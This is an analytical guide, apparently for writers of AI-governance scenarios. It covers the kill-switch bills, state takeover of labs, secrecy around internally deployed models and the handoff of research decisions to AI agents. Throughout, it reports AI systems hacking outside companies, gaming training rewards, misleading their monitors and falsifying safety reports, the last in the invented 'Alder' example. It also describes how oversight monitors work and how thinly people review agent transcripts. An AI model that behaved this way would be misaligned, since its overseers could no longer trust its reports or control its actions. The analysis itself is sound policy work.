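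The secretary may then issue a provisional order lasting 45 days and a final order lasting 90 days, which can be renewed only with a new finding. The company can demand a hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can go to court. Each order must also state the conditions for lifting it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A secretary could make a change to the model specification one of those conditions, and so use the power to stop a model to shape it, for good or bad reasons.

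Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to act before a catastrophe is imminent. OpenAI backs the bill's independent audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

The Kill Switch Act's triggers are easier to meet, and include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Orders would start with milder steps, such as restricting access or reducing computing power, where those were enough. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* stresses that the company would carry out the order and the government would get no access to its servers. Effective control in the first hours would therefore rest with the engineers who can shut the system down, and the scenario writer needs to know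 whether they would obey the government or their chief executive.

A more serious limit for scenarios about the inside of a lab is that the bill might not cover a model the lab never releases. Anadolu reports that the bill applies to companies that offer the system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. Leaving out unreleased models would be odd, because the incident that prompted the bill involved OpenAI models that were still experimental when they broke into Hugging Face.

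Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason that a federal kill switch would be more likely to be misused than to stop an emergency. He also fears that companies would do no more than meet the government's minimum standard. Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, considers it dangerously unclear who would use such a switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified.

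#### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft bill would make it much harder for the government to halt a model. The Commerce Department would have to seek an order from one federal court in Washington. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that no other federal agency could halt a model's development, deployment or internal use on its own. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, says the government would have to prove that nothing less restrictive would work. The judge would not have to defer to the department, and each order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again.

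Suppose the government wants to keep a model switched off for 135 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, one provisional and one final order would be enough if they survived any challenge. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to win in court three times. If it had an 80 per cent chance of winning each time, its chance of keeping the model off for the whole period would be about half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The true figure would probably be higher, since a judge who has granted one order is likely to grant the next unless something has changed.

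Wiblin mainly objects that everything would depend on one department and one court. The draft would also override state laws on safety plans, evaluations and incident reports, and perhaps the states' own power to halt a dangerous model. He suggests letting state attorneys general petition the same court, so that a reluctant Commerce secretary could not block every case. He thinks that without something like this, the company would mostly decide for itself whether to stop.

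The draft is easier to understand after the events of February and June. In comments included in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock notes that emergency shutdown and rulemaking are the powers a president could most easily abuse against a company he disliked. Someone who takes safety seriously might weaken them for that reason. The post itself is less forgiving and argues that Anthropic put its business interests first.

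Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company wants only narrow limits on state law and would revise the draft. In a statement thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he promised the states a clearer role in standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. When Wiblin wrote, the company had not offered to let states order a halt themselves.

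Wiblin's petition idea seems the best of the suggested fixes, because a judge could still block a vindictive president, while a friendly Commerce secretary could no longer stand in the way. It would still be slow if a court needed weeks to assess evidence that only the lab's own engineers understood.

None of these proposals was close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* showed the House bill still in committee in September, and senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive package. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes another plan by the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee for federal safety standards and independent audits before release. On 5 November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) called Anthropic's text an early draft and one of several competing proposals. A scenario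 that starts in late 2026 should begin with a state that has weak formal powers and a president willing to use whatever other powers he has.

### How scenarios bring the state in

The best-known forecast that the state will absorb the labs is "The Project", a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected alarm to spread through Washington as AI systems improved, and some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the labs would join more or less voluntarily.

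Aschenbrenner suggested a joint venture between the government, labs and cloud companies, and did not expect the labs to be literally nationalised. He compared the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with contractors such as Boeing and Lockheed Martin. His central argument is that superintelligence would be a decisive military technology, and that it would be absurd for a start-up's chief executive to control it. A government, he argued, at least has a chain of command, courts and long experience of handling dangerous weapons.

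By late 2026 officials were alarmed, but the joint project had not begun. Trump was resisting tighter regulation and asking the companies to police themselves. This shows that officials can fear a technology and still leave it with the companies. It doesn't refute Aschenbrenner, because his dates are still ahead. But a scenario with a state takeover in 2027 needs either an event that changes the president's mind or a different president.

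*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a slower route through a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. The partners would first agree on a pilot project and invest more if it went well. They would absorb the remaining projects and seek agreements with adversaries only after that. Access to advanced chips would be the main reason to join.

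Belfield expects all this to take years or decades, so his proposal suits a scenario with gradual AI progress. His case also depends on training runs becoming too expensive for all but the richest companies and states. He accepts that the reasons for a joint project would be much weaker if cheaper methods let a small lab catch up. The pilot is the useful part for a scenario writer, because it gives the characters a chance to learn that the arrangement doesn't work before everyone has joined.

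### One national project or several companies

Arguments for a single project usually begin with security. A rival state that steals the weights gets the result of billions of dollars of work, and companies are poor at stopping spies. Belfield, citing a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, says no company reached the third level in 2024. A lab at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. A government could supply guards, vetting and intelligence about attackers, and would have fewer sites to protect.

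In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), written for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson were unsure whether merging the projects would improve security overall, because a single project would be a more tempting target and the government might help separate companies protect themselves anyway.

Merging would end the race between American labs, and a project with no domestic competitor could spend longer on testing. But China might see a national project as a military programme and speed up, which could make the remaining race worse. Whether a merger allows more time depends on how far ahead of China the merged project is. A writer should set that lead before deciding how cautious the project's managers can be.

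The accountability argument for state control is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and that officials answer to courts and Congress. But courts and Congress can check the project only if they can find out what it is doing, and they can learn less about a secret programme than about a company with customers and shareholders. A scenario in which Congress checks the project has to specify which members have clearance and how they can act on what they learn.

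Hadshar and Davidson tentatively opposed centralising, mainly because a single project would give more power to fewer people. Wiblin thinks the most dangerous arrangement would give control of AI companies to the people who already control the military and the intelligence services, and he would rather leave more of the job to states such as California.

One reply is that having several companies also means having several leaders who might misuse their systems. To see roughly what the disagreement depends on, suppose that the leaders of any project have a 10 per cent chance of trying to seize power, and that an attempt from a single national project succeeds 80 per cent of the time because nobody else has comparable AI to resist it. The chance of a successful takeover is then 8 per cent.

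With three equal and independent labs, the chance that at least one group of leaders makes an attempt rises to 27 per cent. If the rivals' systems cut each attempt's chance of success to 20 per cent, the overall risk is 5.9 per cent, and keeping three labs is safer. If they cut that chance only to 40 per cent, the overall risk is 11.5 per cent, and merging is safer. The two arrangements are equally risky when an attempt against rivals has about a 27 per cent chance of success, roughly a third of the original 80 per cent.

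These numbers are invented, but the rule is useful. Three labs are safer only if competition cuts an attempt's chance of success by about two-thirds. That is plausible when the labs are equally advanced and watch each other closely, but much less so when one is six months ahead, because the others then add possible culprits without adding much resistance. The calculation also assumes that officials and executives are equally tempted and equally able, but a president who already commands an army might need less help from AI to succeed.

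A government has a reason to wait, because it can merge three labs later but would struggle to split one project into three independent labs after their staff, weights and secrets had mixed. However, if it waits, the leading lab may become too powerful to absorb.

### The same people under a new owner

A takeover changes who owns the lab or gives it orders, but it does not determine how many people make the important decisions. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) find in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that senior people, including chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees, still approve steps such as costly training runs and deployments. A government that took over next month would need most of them, because it has few people of its own who could judge whether a training run is safe. It would probably give the existing managers new titles and add an official or two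 above them.

Alder, the invented company, has a new model that sometimes reports safety checks it never ran. Suppose the president brings Alder and its rivals into a national project in March 2029, the week of the worrying test result. In one version, Alder's chief executive becomes the project's director and reports to a single White House adviser. The four people who saw the result get security clearances, and Alder's outside directors lose their role. The adviser has heard that China is close behind and does not ask about the tests. The model starts work that afternoon, as it did when the chief executive alone controlled the company.

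In the other version, internal deployment needs the signatures of the director, the head of a separate testing agency and an inspector the director cannot dismiss. All three see the test result, and the inspector can take it to a congressional committee. The testing agency refuses to sign. State ownership of the project is the same in both versions.

Power is in some ways more concentrated in the first version than it was in the private company. An employee who leaks the test result now risks prison as well as dismissal. The staff can still threaten to resign together, as OpenAI's did in 2023, but after a merger no rival lab is left to hire them. The former rivals' AI systems can no longer check Alder's for secret loyalties either, since one management controls them all.

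A state takeover can also break up control that too few people held. If one founder can outvote everyone else at the company, a director whom the president can dismiss and Congress can question would be easier to remove. But the president would then have a say over the model specification, and an ambitious president could use that power as an ambitious founder might.

If the state takes over, the writer has to redraw the control map for the day after, with government posts in it. The row for who can dismiss the chief executive becomes a row for who can dismiss the project's director. If only the president can, the writer should look next at the row for the model specification, because a director who wants to keep the job may change the specification at the president's request.

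## Setting what staff, regulators and the public know

A company can keep quiet about a model's existence, what it can do, what staff use it for, who may use it, and what has gone wrong. Most staff, the board, regulators, rivals and the public can each learn each of these five facts at a different time. Scenarios often reduce this to one date on which the leading project "goes secret". Treating each fact and group separately gives the scenario writer twenty-five settings. Most can stay at a sensible default, but two or three often decide the plot.

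Anthropic handled these settings very differently within a single year. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported in April that the company was refusing to release a model called Mythos Preview until it had safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities. The head of Anthropic's red team, which tests its models for dangerous abilities, openly described how well Mythos Preview found and exploited software flaws. The public therefore knew that the model existed and roughly what it could do, but couldn't use it.

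Anthropic finished training three more models between July and October. Outsiders first read about them on 5 November, under codenames, in an independent review that The Indian Express covered in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* By then, the oldest had gone unannounced for three to just over four months.

Scenarios need a separate setting for who can use the model, because a company can grant access as a favour. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described both labs choosing which security teams could use their strongest hacking models. A bank on the list can find security flaws in its software before criminals do, while its competitor has to wait. A chief executive in a scenario could use such a list to win over a ministry or punish a critic without hiding anything about the model.

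### Why the best systems stay inside

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues predicted in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025) that the most advanced AI systems would first be used inside the companies that built them. They wrote the report for Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems.

Stix and colleagues expected companies to use a growing number of systems only internally, perhaps for as long as those systems remained in service. They expected this mostly for economic reasons. AI researchers are a lab's scarcest and most valuable staff, so a model that can do some of their work may be worth more to the company in-house than on sale. The leading lab also gets the best research assistance, which can put it further ahead. It then has a reason to sell less, because competitors learn from every release what is possible.

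The version that staff use may also differ from the one on sale. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies often do research with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. An internal system may have permission to read the company's code, launch training runs or direct other AI systems. The public can know a model by name, and even use it every day, without knowing what it can do with those permissions.

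Apollo's report describes two dangers. In one, a lab unknowingly lets a deceptive AI system run its research. The other is an undetected concentration of power, which begins when a company makes the ordinary business decision to give its best unreleased systems to its own researchers. Those systems speed up the work that produces their successors, and progress may eventually accelerate into an "intelligence explosion". None of this requires a product launch, so Stix and colleagues argue that the company could gather power without anyone outside noticing or limiting it, and that this could disrupt democratic institutions gradually or abruptly.

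This path doesn't require a secretly loyal AI system, and nobody has to want power at the start. Outsiders who would object don't know what is happening, so they can't act as a check.

The story is weakest where it says the company's rise goes "undetected". A company has to sell something to grow rich, and its suppliers will notice if it buys huge numbers of chips. The story is easier to believe if outsiders see that the company is very successful but misunderstand why, for example by crediting its managers with a strategy that an unreleased model devised.

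Part of the prediction had come true by late 2026, since Anthropic's unreleased models were speeding up its research. But the labs were still selling their models. On 9 June, nine weeks after the news that it was withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Fable 5, a version of the same class of models. A delay of weeks or months is therefore a better default assumption than permanent secrecy, at least while a lab needs revenue from customers to pay for its computing power.

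### What secrecy protects

Companies have good reasons for some secrecy. Details of a lab's security and monitoring would help thieves, and Charnock, Moreno and colleagues add in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that a misaligned model could use them to evade its safeguards. A model that writes working attacks on common software is dangerous in the wrong hands. Disclosure can also expose trade secrets. If a lab reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal research, rivals learn its strategy and may hurry to do the same.

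Each reason for secrecy justifies hiding some facts but not others. The risk of misuse justifies limiting who may use a model, but not hiding that it exists. Fear of theft justifies withholding the design of a monitoring system, but not the number of times it failed. A writer can use this to judge a fictional executive's excuse. If the company hides a failed safety test and says that disclosing it would help hackers, a sharp board member should ask how the result would help them.

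Charnock and colleagues sort what a developer should disclose into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. They want to know, for instance:

- how much of the company's internal computing goes to models used for sensitive work such as AI research;
- how long those models work without a person steering them;
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews;
- whether anyone has deliberately tried to get a model past its monitors;
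- roughly how many employees have access, and how senior they are.

They count a model as internally deployed even if it is also on sale, provided it does sensitive work inside the lab. Kwon and Casper, like Stix and colleagues, count only systems available exclusively to the developer. A rule using the narrower definition could miss a commercial model that also generates training data for its successor.

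The proposal for handling secrets is to tell different people different amounts. The public would get summaries, and regulators or trusted outsiders would get the details under confidentiality agreements. Some facts could become public after a short delay. Charnock and colleagues admit that this doesn't protect a company's reputation from a regulator that dislikes what it reads. They think the company still benefits, because it can fix problems before they cause an accident.

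Apollo's version would come earlier, before a company used a powerful system internally. The company would describe the system's abilities, test results and safeguards to cleared staff and government agencies. One internal team would supervise the system's use, and a separate board would oversee decisions to deploy it. In return, the government might offer better security or access to energy, which would give a reluctant chief executive something to bargain for.

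Confidential access has already exposed faults. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. He spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

An outsider who reads secret material can also disagree in public. In May 2026 METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Part of the company's case was a survey of how staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was too small. For an updated review, METR also saw an internal review of the report and some monitoring results that Anthropic had not published.

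The drawback of confidential disclosure is that everyone else has to trust whoever reads the report. Disclosure to one official loyal to a small group could even strengthen that group, because the company could truthfully say it had informed the government. A scenario should therefore specify who receives the report and what they may do with it.

### What the law requires

The main rules on internal use in late 2026 come from California, New York and the European Union. Unless noted otherwise, the table follows Kwon and Casper, who read the laws as they stood in January 2026.

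| | Status in late 2026 | What the company must tell about internal use | Deadline for incidents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Confidential summaries of risk, every quarter | 15 days | Nobody independent checks the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Confidential summaries of risk, every quarter; developers must also register | 72 hours | The same, and no protection for whistleblowers |
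| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but supports duties in the EU's AI Act that began in August 2025 | Reports that include a model's use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models | Reporting covers a model's whole life | The detailed report is due only when a model goes on the market |

New York finalized the text of its law after January, so a writer whose plot depends on a detail should check the current wording. A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand code, data and weights, but they could enforce it only after a company released a system.

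Kwon and Casper find three gaps in these rules. The rules' scope is unclear, partly because the two state laws use words such as "extensively" without defining them. The EU rules probably cover a system that a company puts into service for its own use, but systems that exist solely for scientific research are exempt. A lab could argue that its research agents qualify for that exemption.

Stix and colleagues were more hopeful. They examined more than twenty American and European legal texts and found that "deploy" could usually cover more than public release. Both findings can be right, because a company can read the word narrowly until a court rules, even if the court could read it broadly. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's agreement with Britain fails for this reason.

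The rules also provide for checks at fixed times, although a lab may change its internal systems continuously. A model first used the day after a quarterly summary can run for about three months before it appears in the next one. Neither state law specifies which changes require an earlier update, and under the EU code the company itself judges whether a change is important enough for a new assessment.

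The most serious gap is that regulators depend on the company for nearly everything they know. An internal system doesn't attract the complaints, academic tests and press coverage that a public product does, and officials can't demand documents about a system they don't know exists. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, where companies submit their plans before testing begins.

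Companies may have to report more in the future. Pistillo and colleagues note that in November 2026 a California state agency recommended requiring companies to report how far they have automated their AI research. For now, a scenario set in early 2027 should show regulators receiving short, infrequent summaries that they can't easily verify.

### How long outsiders waited in 2026

Before outsiders learn about an incident, the company has to realise what happened, and then somebody has to decide to tell them. A long delay can mean ignorance, concealment or both, so the writer should set the length of each step separately.

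The Hugging Face breach was mostly a failure by OpenAI to realise that its own agents were involved. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI established its agents' role only on 20 July. METR published a detailed independent investigation on 26 August, according to its *Featured Research* list, nearly six weeks after the first disclosure.

In another case, an AI agent had access to a Medicare portal in June, and the government learned about it on 10 September, ten to fifteen weeks later. The dates don't show when the developer found out. In a scenario, that matters more than the total delay, because an executive who learned in June and waited has made a choice that others can punish.

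Things can move much faster inside a company. Pistillo and colleagues describe an OpenAI incident in September in which an automated monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours.

Legal deadlines depend on when the clock starts. If the 72-hour and 15-day limits had both applied to the Hugging Face breach from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 23 July under the shorter limit and 4 August under the longer one. But its staff had traced suspicious activity to the test as early as 27 June. Counting from then, the deadlines would have been 30 June and 12 July, both before Hugging Face said anything. The June activity might not have counted as a reportable incident, and a scenario could show a fictional company's lawyers arguing over that question at length.

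The public also learned of the incidents in several ways. Hugging Face disclosed its own breach. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, and the research group Transluce found traces of early rogue agents on a public website. Companies published some incidents themselves, often several at a time, as OpenAI did on 20 July and Anthropic in October, according to Ta Nea's *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά* (2026).

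Most of these routes depend on a victim or an outside researcher, who can find only what reaches the world outside the company. If an AI system falsifies a safety test or a chief executive rewrites the system's instructions, there may be no outside victim to raise the alarm. The delays of 2026 are therefore probably too short for a scenario about a purely internal failure, where the news has to come from staff, auditors or the company itself.

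### A public verdict with private evidence

In the autumn of 2026 METR spent eleven weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company let METR interview researchers and gave it test scores for unreleased models. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, but METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether it mattered.

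METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Some of the cuts were hard even to describe without revealing what they removed.

The remaining material included METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no sign of a significant bottleneck that would stop the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi complains that the analysis of possible bottlenecks was among the material Anthropic removed. Readers therefore could not examine the reasoning behind METR's conclusion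 about bottlenecks.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would be commercially damaging and would give others a roadmap, increasing the risks that worried METR.

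That is a good argument for hiding research methods, but it applies less clearly to how much computing power the company devoted to safety. Pistillo and colleagues report that a planned check of this figure dropped out of the review midway. The exact figure might reveal something about strategy, but a rounded percentage would reveal much less. Charnock and colleagues recommend such summaries for sensitive computing figures.

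Companies don't always redact heavily. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in an earlier METR assessment of AI agents used inside their companies. Apart from exceptions noted in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), none of them removed anything important to its conclusions. They probably redacted less because of the subject. Evidence about whether agents might escape control is embarrassing, but evidence about how to do research twice as fast would also help competitors.

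#### When the public version is true but incomplete

People can also know a softened version of the truth. Anthropic published a risk report in August and gave METR a private version with more detail. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, and it thought a speedup of more than two times was plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators.

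The public sentence was true, since Anthropic's best estimate was below two and the company thought it more likely too high than too low. But a reader would hardly have guessed how close to two the estimate was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned of that disagreement on 5 November, more than two months after the August report. A scenario can use the same gap when a chief executive needs to reassure Congress without lying.

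Hidden models also mislead outsiders about how fast AI is progressing. As thezvi points out, someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that, apart from one jump, progress had continued at its old rate. The acceleration became clear only once the chart included the unreleased models.

For the same reason, a fixed delay hides more progress as progress speeds up. At 1.9 times the old rate, keeping a model secret for four months hides about 7.6 months of progress at the old pace (4 × 1.9). METR's range gives 6 to about 11 months. A writer whose scenario includes rapid acceleration can have the public fall further behind with every release without changing the lab's habits.

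### What employees told Axios

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about models the companies had not released. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* puts the number of sources at more than two dozen. The sources described systems that had learned to exploit their training rewards and sometimes gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders thought the companies could fix the problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models.

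Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that the unreleased systems were far more capable than the public ones. The companies were discussing whether to keep the strongest for internal use or offer them only to selected users, though Ta Nea stresses that the companies had not decided.

Keeping a dangerous model internal may be the cautious choice if the model could help criminals. But it also prevents users, academics and journalists from noticing the model's faults, and in some cases it avoids rules that apply only after release. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. In a scenario where a responsible company stops releasing its models, the hidden build-up of power that Stix and colleagues described could therefore happen without any bad intention.

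The report is good evidence that many people at two companies were worried enough to speak to a journalist. It is weaker evidence about what the models did, because the sources were anonymous, they were a tiny fraction of the staff, and alarmed people are more likely to talk. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that might slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

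Politicians reacted the same day. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wanted the public to hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz, who said waiting until the next year to act was indefensible. But they had no test results and no named witness. A writer who wants a leak to force a decision, as it does in AI 2027, should give the leaker a document, because warnings from anonymous employees mostly lead to statements from politicians.

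### Filling in the settings for one model

The invented delays below are one possible set for the closed version of Alder. They are counted from the afternoon of the test, when the model that reports safety checks it never ran starts work.

| | Most staff | Board | Regulators | Rivals | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model exists | 1 week | 1 week | 3 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| What it can do | 1 month | 1 month | 3 months | 2 months | 4 months |
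| What Alder uses it for | 1 week | 1 month | 3 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| Who may use it | 1 week | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | Never |
| The false safety reports | 4 months | 3 months | 4 months | 5 months | 5 months |

The regulators' three-month delay matches the schedule of a quarterly summary, and the public's four-month delay is similar to the wait for Anthropic's July model. Engineers have friends at other companies, so rivals learn early that the model exists. News of the test result, in the bottom row, spreads slowly because only four people saw the result and they don't consider it an incident, so no legal deadline has begun.

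Regulators receive their first summary in June, when Alder is already replacing the model with an equally faulty successor. The summary doesn't mention the fault. Telling regulators sooner that the model exists would change little, because they would still have no reason to object.

Letting most staff see the test result within a week is more effective. Some of them run the safety checks, or work beside people who do, and could say at once that a check in the model's report never took place. An official in another city or a director who reads only the summary couldn't do that.

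That change also affects the rest of the row. If two thousand employees know about the false reports in March, the public will probably find out before August. The writer can move the public's date earlier or explain why so many people stay quiet, such as fear of dismissal, the value of their shares or a belief that publicity would help a rival. The story needs an explanation like this in every row where most staff know long before the public does.

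## Placing decisions in the hands of AI systems

If an AI agent writes the proposals for training runs, checks them and summarises the results, the manager who must approve each run may have no basis for refusing. The agent then decides in practice, even though the manager keeps the formal authority. A company can get into this position without anyone choosing to put an AI system in charge.

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research use "handoff" to mean the step-by-step delegation of a lab's research work, review and decisions to its own AI agents. They count handoff as complete only when the agents have both the ability and the authority to handle all three without people.

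### Work, then review, then decisions

The work of developing AI includes writing research code, filtering training data and supplying the rewards that shape a model's behaviour. Review means watching what agents do and checking the quality of their plans and results. Pistillo and colleagues divide decisions into setting direction and authorising. Setting direction means choosing the research questions and experiments. Authorising means making go/no-go decisions on steps that are costly or hard to reverse, such as a large training run, a deployment or a loosening of the controls on AI agents.

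A scenario can let an AI agent set research direction without letting it authorise anything, or the reverse. An agent that only sets direction may fill the research agenda with projects that suit it, but it has to ask a person before using much computing power. How far it gets depends largely on how much it may use without asking. An agent that only authorises could approve the release of a dangerous model that people designed.

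Speed is the main reason one stage leads to the next. Suppose a project takes ten days, eight for work and two for human review. If AI agents do the work eight times as fast, the project takes three days, two of which are review. Doubling the agents' speed again saves half a day, but halving the review time saves a whole day. The more a company speeds up one part of a process, the more the total time depends on the remaining parts, a rule computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

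The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the company has also found that its AI model Claude spends around 80 per cent of a working session waiting for a person, so a session with no waiting would finish in a fifth of the time. The people who slow the agents down may be doing useful work, but an executive in a race can see the delay much more easily than the mistakes those people prevent.

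### How far handoff had gone by late 2026

The table gives the main public figures, which Pistillo and colleagues collected. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the definitions of "leads" and "collaborates" come from a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement).

| Company's figure | Date | What it counts | What it leaves open |
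|---|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged at Anthropic | November 2026 | Code accepted into the company's shared codebase | Who decided what to build |
| AI at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of Anthropic's AI research | August 2026 | Work in which AI does large parts under close human direction, or does more than that | How often people reject the results |
| Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research, up from under 1% in February | August 2026 | Work in which Claude completes most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve | Which research it leads |
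| People read about 50 of some 100,000 flagged transcripts a week at Anthropic | August 2026 | Records of agent activity that an automated monitor marked as possibly harmful | How many real problems both the monitor and the people missed |
| OpenAI's research agents do 5.7 workdays for each human workday | November 2026 | Time that agents spend working | How much of the work is useful |

All these figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic built its index from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that labs have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries its own risk.

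The 26 per cent is also an average, so Claude might lead about a quarter of the work in every team, or nearly all of it in a few teams and almost none elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues point out that an average can hide a line of research in which AI already leads every task. A writer who wants an early handoff can therefore set it in one obscure team while the company's overall figure still looks modest.

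The 50 transcripts that people read are one in 2,000 of those the monitor flags, and the monitor flags only one or two in every thousand. People therefore read between one in a million and one in two million of all transcripts on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Automated checks rank these cases as the most serious, so reading them is far more useful than reading a random sample of the same size. But the ranking helps only if the checks pick out the transcripts that matter.

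A separate monitor checks every action on that platform before it happens, usually within seconds. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions. The share of decisions that people review doesn't reflect this protection, but relying on the monitor also means that AI systems do nearly all the checking of other AI systems.

People who review an agent's work may depend on its account of what it did. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, who found that an agent's explanation can make its reviewer less independent. They also found that labs' public documents name a role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit ends, but no role that can withdraw the approval. In a scenario, a model could therefore stay in use because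 nobody thinks it is their job to stop it.

Decisions have moved to AI systems much less than work or review. Pistillo and colleagues report in their more detailed account that people still set the broad direction of research and make the important go/no-go decisions. This doesn't support their summary, which takes the rise to 26 per cent to mean that safety assessments and deployment decisions are increasingly passing to AI agents. Under Anthropic's definition of "leads", people approve the results, and the company says that no part of its measured research has reached AL5.

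There are early signs that AI agents are taking over some research decisions. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful job left for a person was setting the overall direction. A scenario that starts in late 2026 could reasonably have agents choosing experiments within a project, but an agent approving a billion-dollar training run would need an explanation.

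### How a superior loses decisions without losing authority

Aghion and Tirole used a simple model to argue that effective control depends on who has the information. In it, a superior and a subordinate consider several projects. Some would be disastrous, and anyone who hasn't studied them can't tell which, so an uninformed superior would rather do nothing than choose at random.

The superior has probability E of learning enough to choose a project, and the subordinate has probability e. An informed superior picks the project they like best. If only the subordinate is informed, the superior approves whatever the subordinate recommends, because the recommendation is on average better than doing nothing. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The subordinate therefore in effect makes the decision with probability (1 − E)e.

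Suppose the subordinate is an AI agent that is informed 90 per cent of the time. If its manager understands 80 per cent of the decisions, the agent in effect makes 18 per cent of them (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18). If the manager's understanding falls to 10 per cent, the agent's share rises to 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), even though the agent is no better informed than before and the manager still has the right to refuse every proposal.

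The model also explains why a sensible manager might let this happen. The more often the agent is informed, the less reason a busy manager has to study the projects. Suppose the manager's best project is worth B to the manager, and the agent's favourite is worth 80 per cent of that on average. If the agent is informed only 30 per cent of the time, a manager who doesn't study the projects can expect 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24B, so studying them is worth the other 0.76B. If the agent is informed 90 per cent of the time, studying them is worth only 0.28B.

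Pistillo and colleagues cite a recent trial in which, 86 per cent of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had been secretly told to favour. They don't say how often people would have chosen it without the agent, so it is hard to tell how much the agent influenced them. The result does fit the model, in which people approve what an informed adviser recommends.

#### Where the analogy fails

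The model treats the manager's knowledge as separate from the agent's, but in a lab the manager may learn about a project mainly from the agent's summary. E then partly measures how informed the manager feels, and the agent may influence even decisions the manager seems to make alone.

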